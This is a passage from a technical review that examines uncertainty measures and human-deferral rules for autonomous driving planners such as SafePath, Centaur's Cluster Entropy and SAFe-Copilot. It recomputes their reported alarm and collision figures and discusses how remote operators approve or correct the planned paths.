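SafePath's coverage target sets how often a safe path stays in the set, but doesn't limit how many dangerous paths stay with it. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on the dangerous paths instead, so that its monitor misses at most about 10% of the paths that would lead to a collision. A vision-language model receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and classifies the path as safe or unsafe.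 Calibration then sets a separate threshold for each label, giving more weight to past scenes that resemble the current one.

The team tested it on 15,321 frames from a driving simulator, in scenarios that the calibration hadn't included. Without calibration, one model flagged 4.6% of the dangerous paths and the other 39.1%. With calibration, they flagged 89.6% and 88.4%. A version with one threshold for both labels flagged only 70.9% and 66.7%, because there were many safe paths and they dominated the average.

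The trade-off was a false alarm on 51.8% of the safe paths with the first model and 44.5% with the second. About 16% of the paths in the test were dangerous, so roughly three in four alarms from the first model were false. Among the paths without an alarm, about 4% were dangerous, compared with 16% overall. If every alarm went to a human, the deferral rate would be 58%. SafePath can defer less often partly because it doesn't try to identify every dangerous path.

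### How much depends on the human

The proof of SafePath's guarantee assumes that the outcome is safe whenever a human intervenes. An empty set, for instance, is a failure of the filter, but it can count as a success in the proof because a human then takes over.

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.95, SafePath deferred 35% of decisions. Suppose 97% of the decisions the car handled itself were safe. The overall safety rate then depends on how often the human's decisions are safe, as follows.

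| Human's decisions that are safe | All decisions that are safe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.1% |
| 95% | 96.3% |
| 90% | 94.6% |
| 85% | 92.8% |

Overall accuracy is 98% with a perfect human and 93% with one who is right 85% of the time. An operator who needs 95% would have to find people who are right in at least 91.3% of the deferred scenes.

Whether deferral helped depends on how often the planner's own choice would have been safe in the same 35% of cases, which the table doesn't report. If it would have been safe in 90% of them, the total without deferral is 94.6%, and deferring to a person who is right 85% of the time makes the car less safe. If it would have been safe in only 70%, the total without deferral is 87.6%, and deferring to the same person makes the car clearly safer.

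The correction for human error worked out for KnowNo also applies to SafePath. With a target of 90%, 35% of decisions deferred and a human error rate of 15%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 84.75%, even if every other premise of the proof is true.

SafePath exposes fewer decisions to human error than KnowNo does. In the driving test KnowNo deferred every decision, so it would be only as safe as the human. With the weaker person, that would be 85%, against 92.8% for SafePath under the assumptions above. With a perfect human, KnowNo would be safer, at 100% against 98.1%. KnowNo is the safer rule only if the human chooses safely in more than 97% of the scenes that KnowNo would defer and SafePath would drive.

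A deferral rate of 35% would also be very high for a car on the road. If the car made a separate decision every three seconds, it would make 1,200 an hour and hand over 420 of them. The deferrals would come in clusters, because a car behind a van faces much the same choice three seconds later. Even so, somebody would have to be ready to take over for much of the trip, which is close to having a driver.

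### Comparing paths as text

SafePath measures similarity with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

This works well for sentences such as "pass the van on the left" and "overtake the van on its left side". Driving paths are harder because most of their content is in coordinates. Suppose a bollard stands 12 metres ahead in the middle of the lane. One path passes it on the left through the point (−1.5, 12.0) and another passes it on the right through (1.5, 12.0), so as text the two points differ only by a minus sign.

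Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well 13 embedding models handle numbers. Each of the 1,000 test items paired a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. A model passed an item if its embedding of the question was closer to the correct answer. The models averaged 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. For numbers with two decimal places, a likely format for coordinates, the average was 51.1%. The models also treated 8% and 0.08 as different values.

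The test used financial sentences and was harder than what SafePath requires. To pass it, an embedding must capture that 20 is more than 15, whereas SafePath needs only a lower similarity for paths that are further apart. An embedding could fail the test and still work reasonably well for SafePath. But the result gives little reason to think that a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to any particular distance in metres, or that the same threshold corresponds to the same distance for paths written in different formats. The car could instead compute the distance between the two paths at each moment directly from their coordinates, without a language model, and get an answer in metres.

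### Similar paths and safe paths

A better distance measure would not solve the whole problem, because similarity and safety are different properties. The van scene offers all four combinations.

| Surviving plans and scene | Similar? | Equally safe? | What SafePath does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, empty road | Yes | Yes | Drives A, correctly |
| A and B, and only B clears an oncoming car | Yes | No | Drives whichever has the lower collision score |
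| A and C, empty road | No | Yes | Defers without need |
| A and C, and a car may be hidden behind the van | No | No | Defers, which helps if the human can tell |

The second row is the dangerous case because the car's only protection is the collision score, which has to capture a difference that the similarity measure missed. In the example above, A has the lower score, so an error in the predicted speed of the oncoming car would be enough to cause a crash.

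Nearly identical paths on either side of an obstacle belong in the same row if the two sides aren't equally safe. If both paths leave enough room around the bollard, the choice of side hardly matters and a false consensus does no harm. If the obstacle is instead a cyclist drifting to the left, the two paths may still be only three metres apart, but one of them leads into her.

Robotics has a stricter test for this. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* gives the standard definition, under which two paths with the same start and end are homotopic if one can be bent gradually into the other without crossing an obstacle. Paths to the left and right of the cyclist fail this test however close together they are, so a car that used it would never merge them.

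Homotopy is defined only for paths with the same end point, so it can't compare passing the van with waiting behind it. Checking it can also be computationally inefficient, according to the 2024 paper. A purely spatial version would treat A and B as the same even if B gets through before the oncoming car and A doesn't. *Spatiotemporal motion planning with combinatorial reasoning for autonomous driving* (2022) therefore distinguishes manoeuvres by the order in which the car passes other road users as well as the side on which it passes them. It also cites an argument that the strict mathematical definition doesn't group driving paths suitably. Cluster Entropy uses a coarser alternative, sorting paths into a few groups by direction.

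The case in the third row adds delay but doesn't reduce safety, since the human is only expressing a preference. Raising δ makes the case in the second row rarer, but it also adds needless deferrals by separating pairs of options that are equally safe.

A rule could instead check whether the chosen path is good enough. *REINS* (2026), a newer planner that uses a language model, simulates the outcome of each proposed manoeuvre and releases it to the controller only if the predicted path passes a series of fixed checks. It stores the manoeuvres that pass as rules for similar scenes, so the language model is needed less over time, and planning takes 1.9 to 4.6 milliseconds. In tests, collisions fell by nearly 50%. The checks rely on an accurate simulation, so they would also fail if a car were hidden behind the van. But they wouldn't call on a human to choose between passing and waiting when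 both are safe.

### How often SafePath defers

In SafePath's driving test at α = 0.10, the deferral rate rose from 0% with δ = 0.85 to 35% with δ = 0.95. Doula and colleagues present adjusting δ as a way for the user to trade autonomy against safety.

The figure of 0% means that no prediction set was empty and no two surviving paths in any scene had a similarity below 0.85. Either the first model almost always proposed variations on one path, or the embeddings gave high similarities to different paths. In both cases, all the useful settings lie in a narrow band near the top of the scale. An operator who changed the embedding model or the wording of the paths would have to find that band again.

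KnowNo's 100% means that no prediction set in the test contained exactly one option. If SafePath used the same sets, its rule for single paths never applied, and at δ = 0.85 the car always drove on a consensus of several paths.

One can't tell from the two deferral rates whether SafePath deferred the right scenes, because a rule that handed over 35% of scenes at random would have the same rate. To find out, one would have to let the planner drive the deferred scenes and check whether it collided more often in those than in the others.

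### What the collision tests measured

Doula and colleagues tested SafePath in closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what happens next. SafePath succeeded in 98% of runs, while the comparison method succeeded in 73%. They also tested SafePath on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, where its average collision rate was 0.13%.

Both tests ran without any deferral. They measure how well the system generates, filters and selects paths, and the improvement in closed-loop success suggests that it does this well in simple simulated traffic. No human, real or simulated, took over in the collision tests, so they provide no evidence that SafePath's deferrals prevent collisions.

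The nuScenes result also needs some care, because the car never drives the planned path and nobody reacts to it. The test takes a planned path for the next three seconds, places a car-sized box on each point, and checks whether the box overlaps with the recorded positions of other objects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that such open-loop tests often penalise valid alternatives to the path the human driver took, which makes them a poor fit for a method built around several valid paths.

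Researchers use two versions of the collision rate, as *ActiveAD* (2024) explains. One comes from UniAD, a learned driving system. It reports collisions at exactly one, two and three seconds, and counts only vehicles as obstacles. The other comes from ST-P3, an earlier system. It reports the average up to each of those times, and counts pedestrians as well as vehicles.

SafePath's reported reduction in collisions of up to 70% appears to mix two versions of the collision rate, UniAD's and ST-P3's. Its main comparison is with *GPT-Driver* (2023), an earlier planner based on a language model, which used UniAD's version. *WAM-Diff* (2025) later gave GPT-Driver's average collision rate as 0.44% under UniAD's version and 0.17% under ST-P3's. SafePath's rate of 0.13% is 70% lower than 0.44%. If that rate was measured with ST-P3's version, however, it should be compared with 0.17%, and the reduction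 is 24%.

The choice of version of the collision test can reverse a ranking. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared a hand-written planner with UniAD's learned one. Under UniAD's version of the test, the hand-written planner collided in 0.75% of cases and UniAD's planner in 0.28%. Under a stricter test that averages over time, the rates were 0.14% and 0.53%. Most of the collisions under UniAD's version came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarse test misplaced its box. The planner with the lowest path error on nuScenes was also not the best in closed-loop simulation.

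Differences this small reflect very few events. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) points out that a gap between 0.19% and 0.14% amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. On that scale, the gap between 0.17% and 0.13% is about two samples. Collision rate also misses some obvious errors. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a planned path can leave the road and still have a collision rate of zero.

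Newer planners have reached similar figures without SafePath's filter. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports 0.10% under the ST-P3 version. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NAVSIM has replaced nuScenes as the standard open-loop benchmark since 2025.

### Which part of SafePath does the work

Doula and colleagues also report results for SafePath's stages separately. The figures for the first stage alone are identical to those for GPT-Driver in the main comparison. Perhaps the first stage is GPT-Driver, or perhaps the team reused GPT-Driver's published results. Figures from the comparison of stages also reappear in two later tables, under different settings. Changing a setting would normally shift a collision rate at least slightly, so it isn't clear from the tables which configuration produced which result or how much each stage contributes.

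In one comparison of ways to choose among the surviving paths, taking the path with the highest score from the second language model led to more collisions than picking one at random. This supports SafePath's use of a separate collision score for the final choice. It also casts doubt on the filter, which uses the second model's scores to decide which paths survive. If the highest-scoring path is no safer than a random one, those scores contain little information about safety, and a filter based on them has to keep nearly every path to reach its coverage target. The average of 4.82 surviving paths is consistent with this explanation.

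The abstract's other main figure is a 77% reduction in planning uncertainty. This measures the planner's output, not what happens on the road, so it doesn't mean the car makes 77% fewer mistakes. A planner that proposes five versions of the same overtaking maneuver has little uncertainty, but all five are wrong if a car is coming the other way. Under SafePath's rule, lower uncertainty also makes the car defer less often, which is an improvement only if the human wasn't needed in the scenes where it no longer defers.

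To test whether handing control to a human reduces collisions, researchers would have to run the scenes that SafePath defers at δ = 0.95 with the planner following its own best path, and again with people driving. The people would get only the view and the few seconds that a real takeover allows, and researchers would compare the number of collisions.

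## Cluster Entropy: measuring disagreement between groups of paths

SafePath calls a human over a single dissimilar path, even if that path barely passed the filter. Cluster Entropy instead sorts the paths into groups and measures how evenly the planner's support is spread over them. It comes from Centaur, a March 2025 system for planners that score a fixed set of paths. When the groups disagree, Centaur adjusts the planner while the car is driving rather than calling a human. The Centaur paper also tests the measure as a failure alarm, which a deferral rule would need.

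### From 8,192 stored paths to one number

Centaur builds on Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores the same 8,192 stored four-second trajectories in every scene. Centaur computes Cluster Entropy from these scores in four steps.

1. It samples 100 trajectories, favouring those that did well on average in the training scenes.
2. It assigns each one to the nearest of five anchors, which are trajectories in different directions, such as forward, slight left and sharp left.
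3. It adds up the scores in each group and scales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It computes the Shannon entropy of the five totals, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

With p(g) as the total for group g, the formula is

H = −Σ p(g) · ln p(g)

H is 0 when one group has all the support and reaches its maximum of ln 5, or about 1.61, when all five groups have equal support. The developers set the alarm threshold at 0.8, about half the maximum.

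For the van, suppose the groups are passing on the left (0.75), waiting (0.20) and squeezing past on the right (0.05). The entropy is 0.69, so there is no alarm. Without grouping, the four plans have an entropy of 1.21, which is above the threshold. The difference comes entirely from the choice between A and B, because entropy splits into two parts:

ungrouped entropy = entropy between groups + Σ p(g) · entropy within group g

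The second part is 0.52 here. With the ten nearly identical passes from the KnowNo example, the ungrouped entropy would rise to 2.41, but the grouped entropy would stay at 0.69. *How Many Futures Are Enough?* (2026) notes that current planners can produce such near-duplicates.

Grouping paths can't help when the planner offers no real alternatives. *PRISM* (2026) is a planner meant to generate varied trajectories, but its repeated samples were nearly identical. The entropy of such samples would be close to 0 in any scene, including those where the car should do something else entirely.

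A single entropy value also doesn't show what kind of disagreement there is. An even split between two groups has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, which matches the van scene to two decimal places even though that scene has a clear favourite. With a threshold of 0.8, a planner split evenly between two groups would never raise an alarm, because exceeding the threshold requires some support for at least three groups.

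### Waiting and going

Waiting has its own group in the van example, but Centaur groups paths by direction. At a zebra crossing, driving on and stopping follow the same line, so both would probably join the forward group. If the planner gave each 0.5, the entropy would be 0 even if driving on would hit a pedestrian. A stopping path might be closer to a different anchor, but no anchor represents stopping. The entropy would probably still reflect the conflict behind the van, because the van blocks the other forward paths and leaves waiting in a group of its own.

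Much of a planner's error is in speed and timing. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared the paths of VAD, a learned planner, with those of human drivers. After three seconds, the planned position was off by more than a metre along the path in 79.2% of frames, but sideways in only 31.5%. Many of the timing differences may be harmless, since two careful drivers rarely keep exactly the same speed, but grouping paths by direction would miss most of the harmful ones too.

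Centaur's results on 229 difficult scenarios fit this concern. It scored 74.1 overall, compared with 56.5 for Hydra-MDP alone, but in the 11 scenarios that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, it scored 59.3 against Hydra-MDP's 71.6. A version based on semantic entropy scored 84.6 in the same 11 scenarios. Semantic entropy comes from research on language models, where it groups sentences by meaning before measuring uncertainty. Centaur's developers adapted it to group paths by their predicted scores for collisions, progress and so on, which can separate stopping from going. With only 11 scenarios, two or three could account for the whole gap.

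A planner could also group paths by speed. *Commit2Drive* (2026) sorts driving decisions into stopping, slowing, keeping speed and accelerating. Combining these four with Centaur's five directions would give 20 groups and reveal the conflict at the zebra crossing. The labels should come from the paths themselves, because a model's verbal description can differ from its plan. In tests of ORION, a driving model with a language component, the stated decision on whether to yield matched the expert's in 49% of frames, while the planned path matched it in 80%.

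### How often the alarm is right

Centaur tests whether high entropy predicts failure. It defines a failure as a frame in which the planner's overall score on the NAVSIM benchmark is 0, and reports that 15.6% of frames were failures. With a threshold of 0.8, Cluster Entropy caught 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly.

The number of false alarms follows from these figures. In 1,000 frames there are 156 failures, and the alarm catches 98 of them. An accuracy of 73.6% means 736 frames are classified correctly. Of these, 98 are the caught failures and 638 are safe frames with no alarm. The other 206 of the 844 safe frames have false alarms. The alarm therefore goes off in 304 frames, about 30%, and about a third of those are failures. The same calculation works for the other measures the developers tested.

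| Measure | Failures caught | Accuracy | Frames with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster Entropy | 62.8% | 73.6% | 30% | 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 72.2% | 32% | 31% |
| Ungrouped entropy | 61.7% | 70.4% | 33% | 29% |
| Never raising an alarm | 0% | 84.4% | 0% | – |

Grouping the paths removes about 30 false alarms per 1,000 frames compared with ungrouped entropy, a much smaller improvement than the van example suggests.

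The last row has the highest accuracy because failures are rare and accuracy gives missed failures and needless alarms equal weight. Suppose instead that a failure causes 1,000 units of harm and a question causes 5, as in the earlier example, and that the human is always right. Over 1,000 frames, never asking causes 156,000 units of harm, asking when Cluster Entropy raises an alarm causes about 60,000, and always asking causes 5,000, so ranking the three policies by harm reverses their ranking by accuracy.

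The result changes if the human can make mistakes, but the alarm still identifies scenes where the human doesn't have to be very reliable to help. The planner fails in 32% of the frames with an alarm, so asking would be worthwhile under these costs if the human erred in fewer than about 31% of them. The planner fails in 8% of the frames without an alarm, so the human would have to be much more reliable there.

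Raising the threshold cuts the number of alarms without making them much more trustworthy. The developers reported several thresholds for semantic entropy.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Accuracy | Frames with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 61.9% | 46% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 72.2% | 32% | 31% |
| 1.1 | 41.7% | 73.2% | 24% | 27% |
| 1.4 | 10.9% | 82.5% | 5% | 32% |

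Accuracy is highest at the threshold that misses nine in ten failures. The share of alarms that are correct barely changes across thresholds, so even very high entropy is only a modest sign of danger.

The failure rate of 15.6% doesn't fit the rest of the results. If that many frames had scored 0, Hydra-MDP's average could be at most 84.4, but its developers report 90.3. The two figures must come from different frames or different definitions of failure. With an average of 90.3, at most 9.7% of frames can score 0. At that failure rate, at most 22% of alarms would be right if the alarm still caught the same share of failures and sounded in the same share of safe frames.

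On the road, failures should be far rarer. With one failure per 1,000 frames and the same error rates, only about one alarm in 390 would be correct. False alarms also add to the workload of remote operators.

### When an alarm makes the car cautious

The developers also had the car replace its planned path with the closest of 20 cautious fallback paths whenever the entropy exceeded the alarm threshold. The collision-avoidance score rose from 98.4 to 99.7, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 97.8 to 99.5. But the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2, and the overall score from 90.3 to 64.2. The developers conclude that this approach would probably rely too much on human intervention to be practical.

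Alarms in 30% of frames can't explain such a large drop, because even if the car made no progress in those frames, the other 70% would keep the average progress score above 56. The fallback must have replaced far more plans than the detection results imply. The developers also say that Cluster Entropy triggered the fallback most often, but in the detection test it raised fewer alarms than semantic or ungrouped entropy. The result therefore shows what happens when a car falls back nearly all the time. With fallbacks in 30% of frames, the loss would be smaller, though still serious.

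No human took part in the test. A person could recognise a false alarm and let the car continue, which would preserve most of its progress, but could also approve a dangerous path that the fallback would have replaced.

### Lowering the entropy instead

Centaur instead uses test-time training. At each planning step, it computes the Cluster Entropy for the last four frames and makes one small update to the planner to lower it. The update changes only the part of the network that scores trajectories.

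This raised the overall score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the paths that human drivers took. Most of the gain came from leaving more time before a possible collision, while the progress score hardly changed, at 85.9. Grouping accounts for only part of the improvement, since test-time training with ungrouped entropy reached 91.8. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, Centaur averaged 92.1 over three training runs and the semantic entropy version averaged 91.9. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

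On a data-centre graphics card, Hydra-MDP took 244 milliseconds per plan, and one version of test-time training increased this to 357 milliseconds. With updates only in frames with high semantic entropy, the planner took 280 milliseconds and scored 91.3 overall.

A bigger worry is that lower entropy, like SafePath's lower planning uncertainty, doesn't mean fewer mistakes. If an update changed the van scores from 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0.22. It would fall by the same amount if waiting, rather than passing on the left, received the 0.95. With an oncoming car behind the van, only the shift towards waiting would be an improvement, but the shift towards passing is more likely because passing on the left already has the highest score. The planner would then give a dangerous path an even higher score, and an entropy-based alarm would be less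 likely to sound.

The method works on average because the path a planner scores highest is usually the right one, but it helps little when the planner is confidently wrong from the start. The developers show a case in which test-time training raised the scores of two better paths, but not enough to overtake the planner's original choice. Overconfidence seems to be common in learned planners. In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a persistent mismatch between confidence and accuracy, with planners steering off the drivable area because they were confident that they could drive there. Their method estimates the uncertainty for each patch of road and penalises paths that cross uncertain patches.

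### Disagreement between several models

Cluster Entropy measures disagreement between groups of paths from a single model. An older approach trains several models on the same task and checks whether their outputs agree. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, called their version robust imitative planning. Each model estimates how likely an expert driver is to choose a given plan. Their estimates should be similar in familiar scenes and differ in scenes unlike the training data.

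For example, three models might give the following log-likelihoods, where a higher number means that an expert is more likely to choose the plan.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −7 | −1 | −3.0 | −7 | 8.0 |
| Wait | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.7 | −4 | 0.2 |

A planner that uses only the first or third model, or the average, would pass the van, while one that uses the worst estimate would wait. The variance for passing is also high, which can't be seen from a single model's scores.

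Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on hills, unusual turns and roundabouts absent from training. At roundabouts, a single model completed 20% of trials without a violation, and the version using the worst estimate completed 42%. For each method, they also collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance between models was a useful warning sign, but a single model's likelihood was not.

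A variant called AdaRIP hands control to an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. Filos and colleagues present this as a way to get human guidance, but in their tests the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which had also produced the training examples. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, which shows that the models learned from good demonstrations, but the tests didn't measure how well a human would do in the expert's place.

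Several models can still agree on the same mistake, especially when they share components. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses one shared encoder with several output heads to save computation, and calls for expert advice when the heads disagree. None of the heads receive information that the encoder leaves out, so they may all make the same mistake without triggering a call for advice.

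### Checking whether the scene is familiar

Novelty rejection checks the scene instead of the plans. *REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, combines such a check with an estimate of whether the planned path will cause a collision or leave the road. It treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain. This is meant to catch planners that are confident in unfamiliar scenes, such as a left turn across traffic that was missing from the training data.

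The tests used four planners and the nuPlan dataset, with the rarer half of its scenario types counted as unfamiliar. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene, the entropy of a planner's options was higher for the unfamiliar one only 58% to 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. REDOUBT picked out the unfamiliar scene 82% to 85% of the time. But when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, it also accepted 55% to 61% of unfamiliar ones.

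The full system caught 90.5% of what Wang and colleagues call potentially unsafe scenes, which include every unfamiliar scene, even if the car drove through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation contributed 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, and an operator might count them as false alarms.

In tests by Advani and colleagues, the novelty of the scene predicted the planner's failures hardly better than chance, scoring 0.50 to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used the car's current motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.90. Setting aside the 20% of frames it rated riskiest cut the failure rate from 31.4% across all frames to 17.1% in the rest. These figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the frames it set aside were failures, compared with a third for Cluster Entropy.

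However, the two tests defined failure differently. In Advani and colleagues' test, most failures were paths that differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average, and the monitor had the planned path as an input. The monitor did much worse, scoring 0.70, when it had to predict whether the car would come within a metre of another road user, which is closer to what a safety operator needs to know.

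### Using alarms to call for human help

Researchers have recently often judged alarms by how many events they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, and how early. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a monitor on the internal representations of three driving models in simulation. They limited false alarms to 5% of safe frames, which still allows three minutes of false alarms in every hour of safe driving. At that limit, the monitor caught 50% to 73% of failures and gave an average warning of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, counting missed failures as zero.

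Those results used thresholds chosen on the test routes. With thresholds fixed beforehand, a simpler alarm caught 60% of failures on one of the three driving models, against 44% for SRP. This alarm checks how much the planner's successive plans and controls change, which is another form of disagreement within a single model.

Predicting when human drivers will intervene on real roads has proved harder still. In *BATON* (2026), the best model caught only 28% of takeovers when allowed one false alarm per hour. *BATON* also tested the disengagement predictor built into openpilot, a driver-assistance system in public use. The predictor scored 0.293 on a measure where guessing would score 0.122 and a simple baseline scored 0.771. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports an alarm that caught 102 of 308 disengagements, with a median warning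 of one second, and sounded in 2.3% of the periods without a takeover. Drivers also take over when the car would have managed, so not every takeover that a model misses involves danger.

Even a correct alarm may not justify asking a human, because the answer may not change what the car does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* with a system called SIGMA. It constructs several plausible versions of the scene, varying the identity and position of an uncertain object, and plans a path for each. From these it estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan. The car has no reason to ask whether a shape on the far pavement is a bin or a bollard, because the best path is the same either way. The answer does matter when the shape behind the van might be a moving car, because it could change the best path.

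In simulation, SIGMA made 50% fewer unnecessary requests than a system that asked at fixed intervals, and its navigation success rate was more than 6% higher. Its requests went to a larger AI model in the cloud. Chen and colleagues treat that model as slower but more reliable than the car's own software, an assumption that might not hold for a human helper.

Two robotics projects did involve people. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses a calibrated signal to pass control of a robot to an operator when the robot's situation no longer resembles the training demonstrations, and to return control once it does again. In nine real-world tasks, the operators' corrections helped improve the robot and took them much less time than recording complete new demonstrations.

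In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learns from records of past interventions, including how much each one helped, and asks for help only when a human is likely to improve the outcome. Its requests can therefore depend on the operator and the task as well as on the robot's difficulties. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, this reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. A car using this approach would need records of what happened after its operators answered, including when their answers made things worse.

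## Remote operators who approve or choose a path

SafePath's rule stops applying when a human takes over, and its proof treats everything after that as safe. What happens next depends on the human's role. Most recent research systems use remote assistance, in which the human only makes a decision, such as which path to take or whether an obstacle is real. Waymo's cars also send remote staff requests for decisions of this kind.

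### A smoking manhole cover

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) adds remote assistance to an existing driving system without changing its planner. The system uses an arbitration graph, which is a tree of driving behaviours such as following the lane or changing lanes. Each behaviour has one condition for starting and another for continuing. When several could run, the software picks one by fixed priority or by a cost function. Teleoperation is the behaviour with the highest priority. It can start once the car has stood still for 25 seconds, and it continues until the operator hands control back.

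In a simulation of a one-lane road, the car mistook a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The car stops in front of the cover |
| 31 s | The car requests an operator |
| 57 s | The operator sends a changed planning limit |
| 61 s | The operator approves the path that the planner proposes |
| 78 s | The operator hands control back and automated driving resumes |

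The limit belongs to the planner's optimisation problem. The planner looks for a path that makes a lot of progress along the route with little sideways error, provided that at every step

position along the route ≤ stopping point

The stopping point was just before the cover because of the supposed obstacle. The operator moved the stopping point further on, so the planner proposed a path straight over the cover. In the other scenario, a concrete barrier had fallen off a lorry and solid lane markings ruled out a lane change. The operator drew an area on the shoulder, the software added it to the drivable road, and the planner found a way around the barrier.

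The car stood still at the manhole for 55 seconds. The waiting period took 25 seconds, the operator took another 26 to understand the scene and change the limit, and planning and approval took only 4. The operator then watched the car for 17 seconds and could have stopped it at any time.

The car requests help when it is stuck, not when its plans disagree, so a planner that confidently drove past the van into an oncoming car would never request it. The car has already stopped, usually somewhere safe, so the operator's answer saves time but mostly adds risk. If the smoke had come from an open shaft, the planner would have driven the car into the shaft, because the operator had removed the limit that kept it out.

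The simulation shows that the unchanged planner can work with an operator's limits, and that control can pass to the operator and back. It doesn't provide an error rate, because the team tested only two scenarios and chose both to illustrate the method. Even if they were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. The 26 seconds come from a single demonstration, so they don't show how long operators usually need. Le Large and colleagues plan tests with people in real vehicles and want to study what happens when the scene changes after the operator answers.

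### Three other ways to use a human's answer

Other systems involve the human earlier or give them a different task. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) combines the car's plans with those of a driver in the seat. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a remote operator answer questions about traffic and allows for the delay before the answers arrive. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator guide a delivery robot with short instructions.

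| System | Trigger | Human's task | Check on the human's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration graph | 25 seconds at a standstill | Change a limit, approve a path, watch | The planner obeys its remaining limits |
| SAFe-Copilot | Candidate plans vary too much, or the driver intervenes | Steer, brake or accelerate | A vision-language model can overrule it |
| LAVQA | High uncertainty or a rising collision risk | Answer a question or place a waypoint | The planner rejects outdated or impossible commands |
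| AURA | The operator sees a problem | Write an instruction, draw a path or set an arrow | None beyond the robot's own obstacle avoidance |

### When the software can overrule the human

SAFe-Copilot's trigger is the closest of the four to SafePath and Cluster Entropy. It combines two kinds of disagreement:

uncertainty = (α · variance within a frame + β · variance between frames) / (α + β)

The variance within a frame measures how much the candidate plans differ at one moment, and the variance between frames measures how much the average plan changes from one moment to the next. The developers choose the weights α and β by trial, and the car requests help when the result exceeds a threshold. Plans A and B would add little to the variance, while A and C would add more because one moves off and the other stays still. The measure should therefore also detect when plans that follow the same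 line conflict over whether to stop or go, which Centaur's direction groups can miss.

The driver responds with the steering wheel and pedals. The software reduces the car's plan to a label such as "stop", "turn" or "drive forward", and describes the driver's actions in words, such as hard braking. A vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, receives these descriptions along with three camera frames and information about where the driver is looking. It infers what the driver wants, then chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan or a combination of the two.

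Combining the driver's and the car's intentions avoids a problem with averaging their paths. If the driver steers left around the van and the car plans to wait behind it, the average path could run into the back of the van. Combining their intentions could instead produce a plan to wait for the oncoming car and then pass.

KnowNo and SafePath have no comparable way to reject a bad answer. To test the model's ability to do so, Nguyen and colleagues used a mock human whose plan was correct in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. The model accepted every correct plan. When the human was right half the time, the model's decisions were 93% accurate, and 88% of the human plans it accepted were correct. These figures are consistent with 30 cases in which it rejected 13 of 15 wrong plans. When the human was right a quarter of the time, the reported figures are 90% and 80%, which are inconsistent. If the model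 accepted every correct plan, 90% accuracy would mean that only 71% of the accepted plans were correct.

In a survey, 38 people judged 40 of these scenarios from three still images and a text description, and agreed with the chosen plan in 92% of cases. The survey measures only whether the choices look sensible, and people can agree with a plan that leads to a crash.

The driving test used 180 simulated scenarios from the Bench2Drive benchmark. With SAFe-Copilot, the collision rate of the underlying planner, VAD, fell from 46.1% to 38.9%, or from about 83 scenarios to 70, and route completion rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference in collision rates would be about 5 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the 7-point drop. Nguyen and colleagues describe no participants for this test and leave more extensive trials with people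 to future work. The result shows how much a planner can gain from corrective input, but not whether a surprised driver would provide it in time.

If the vision-language model can tell a good plan from a bad one, the car could query it instead of a human, as SIGMA queries a larger model in the cloud. The human adds something only when they have seen or understood something the model hasn't, but the model is also most likely to misjudge the human's plan in those cases.

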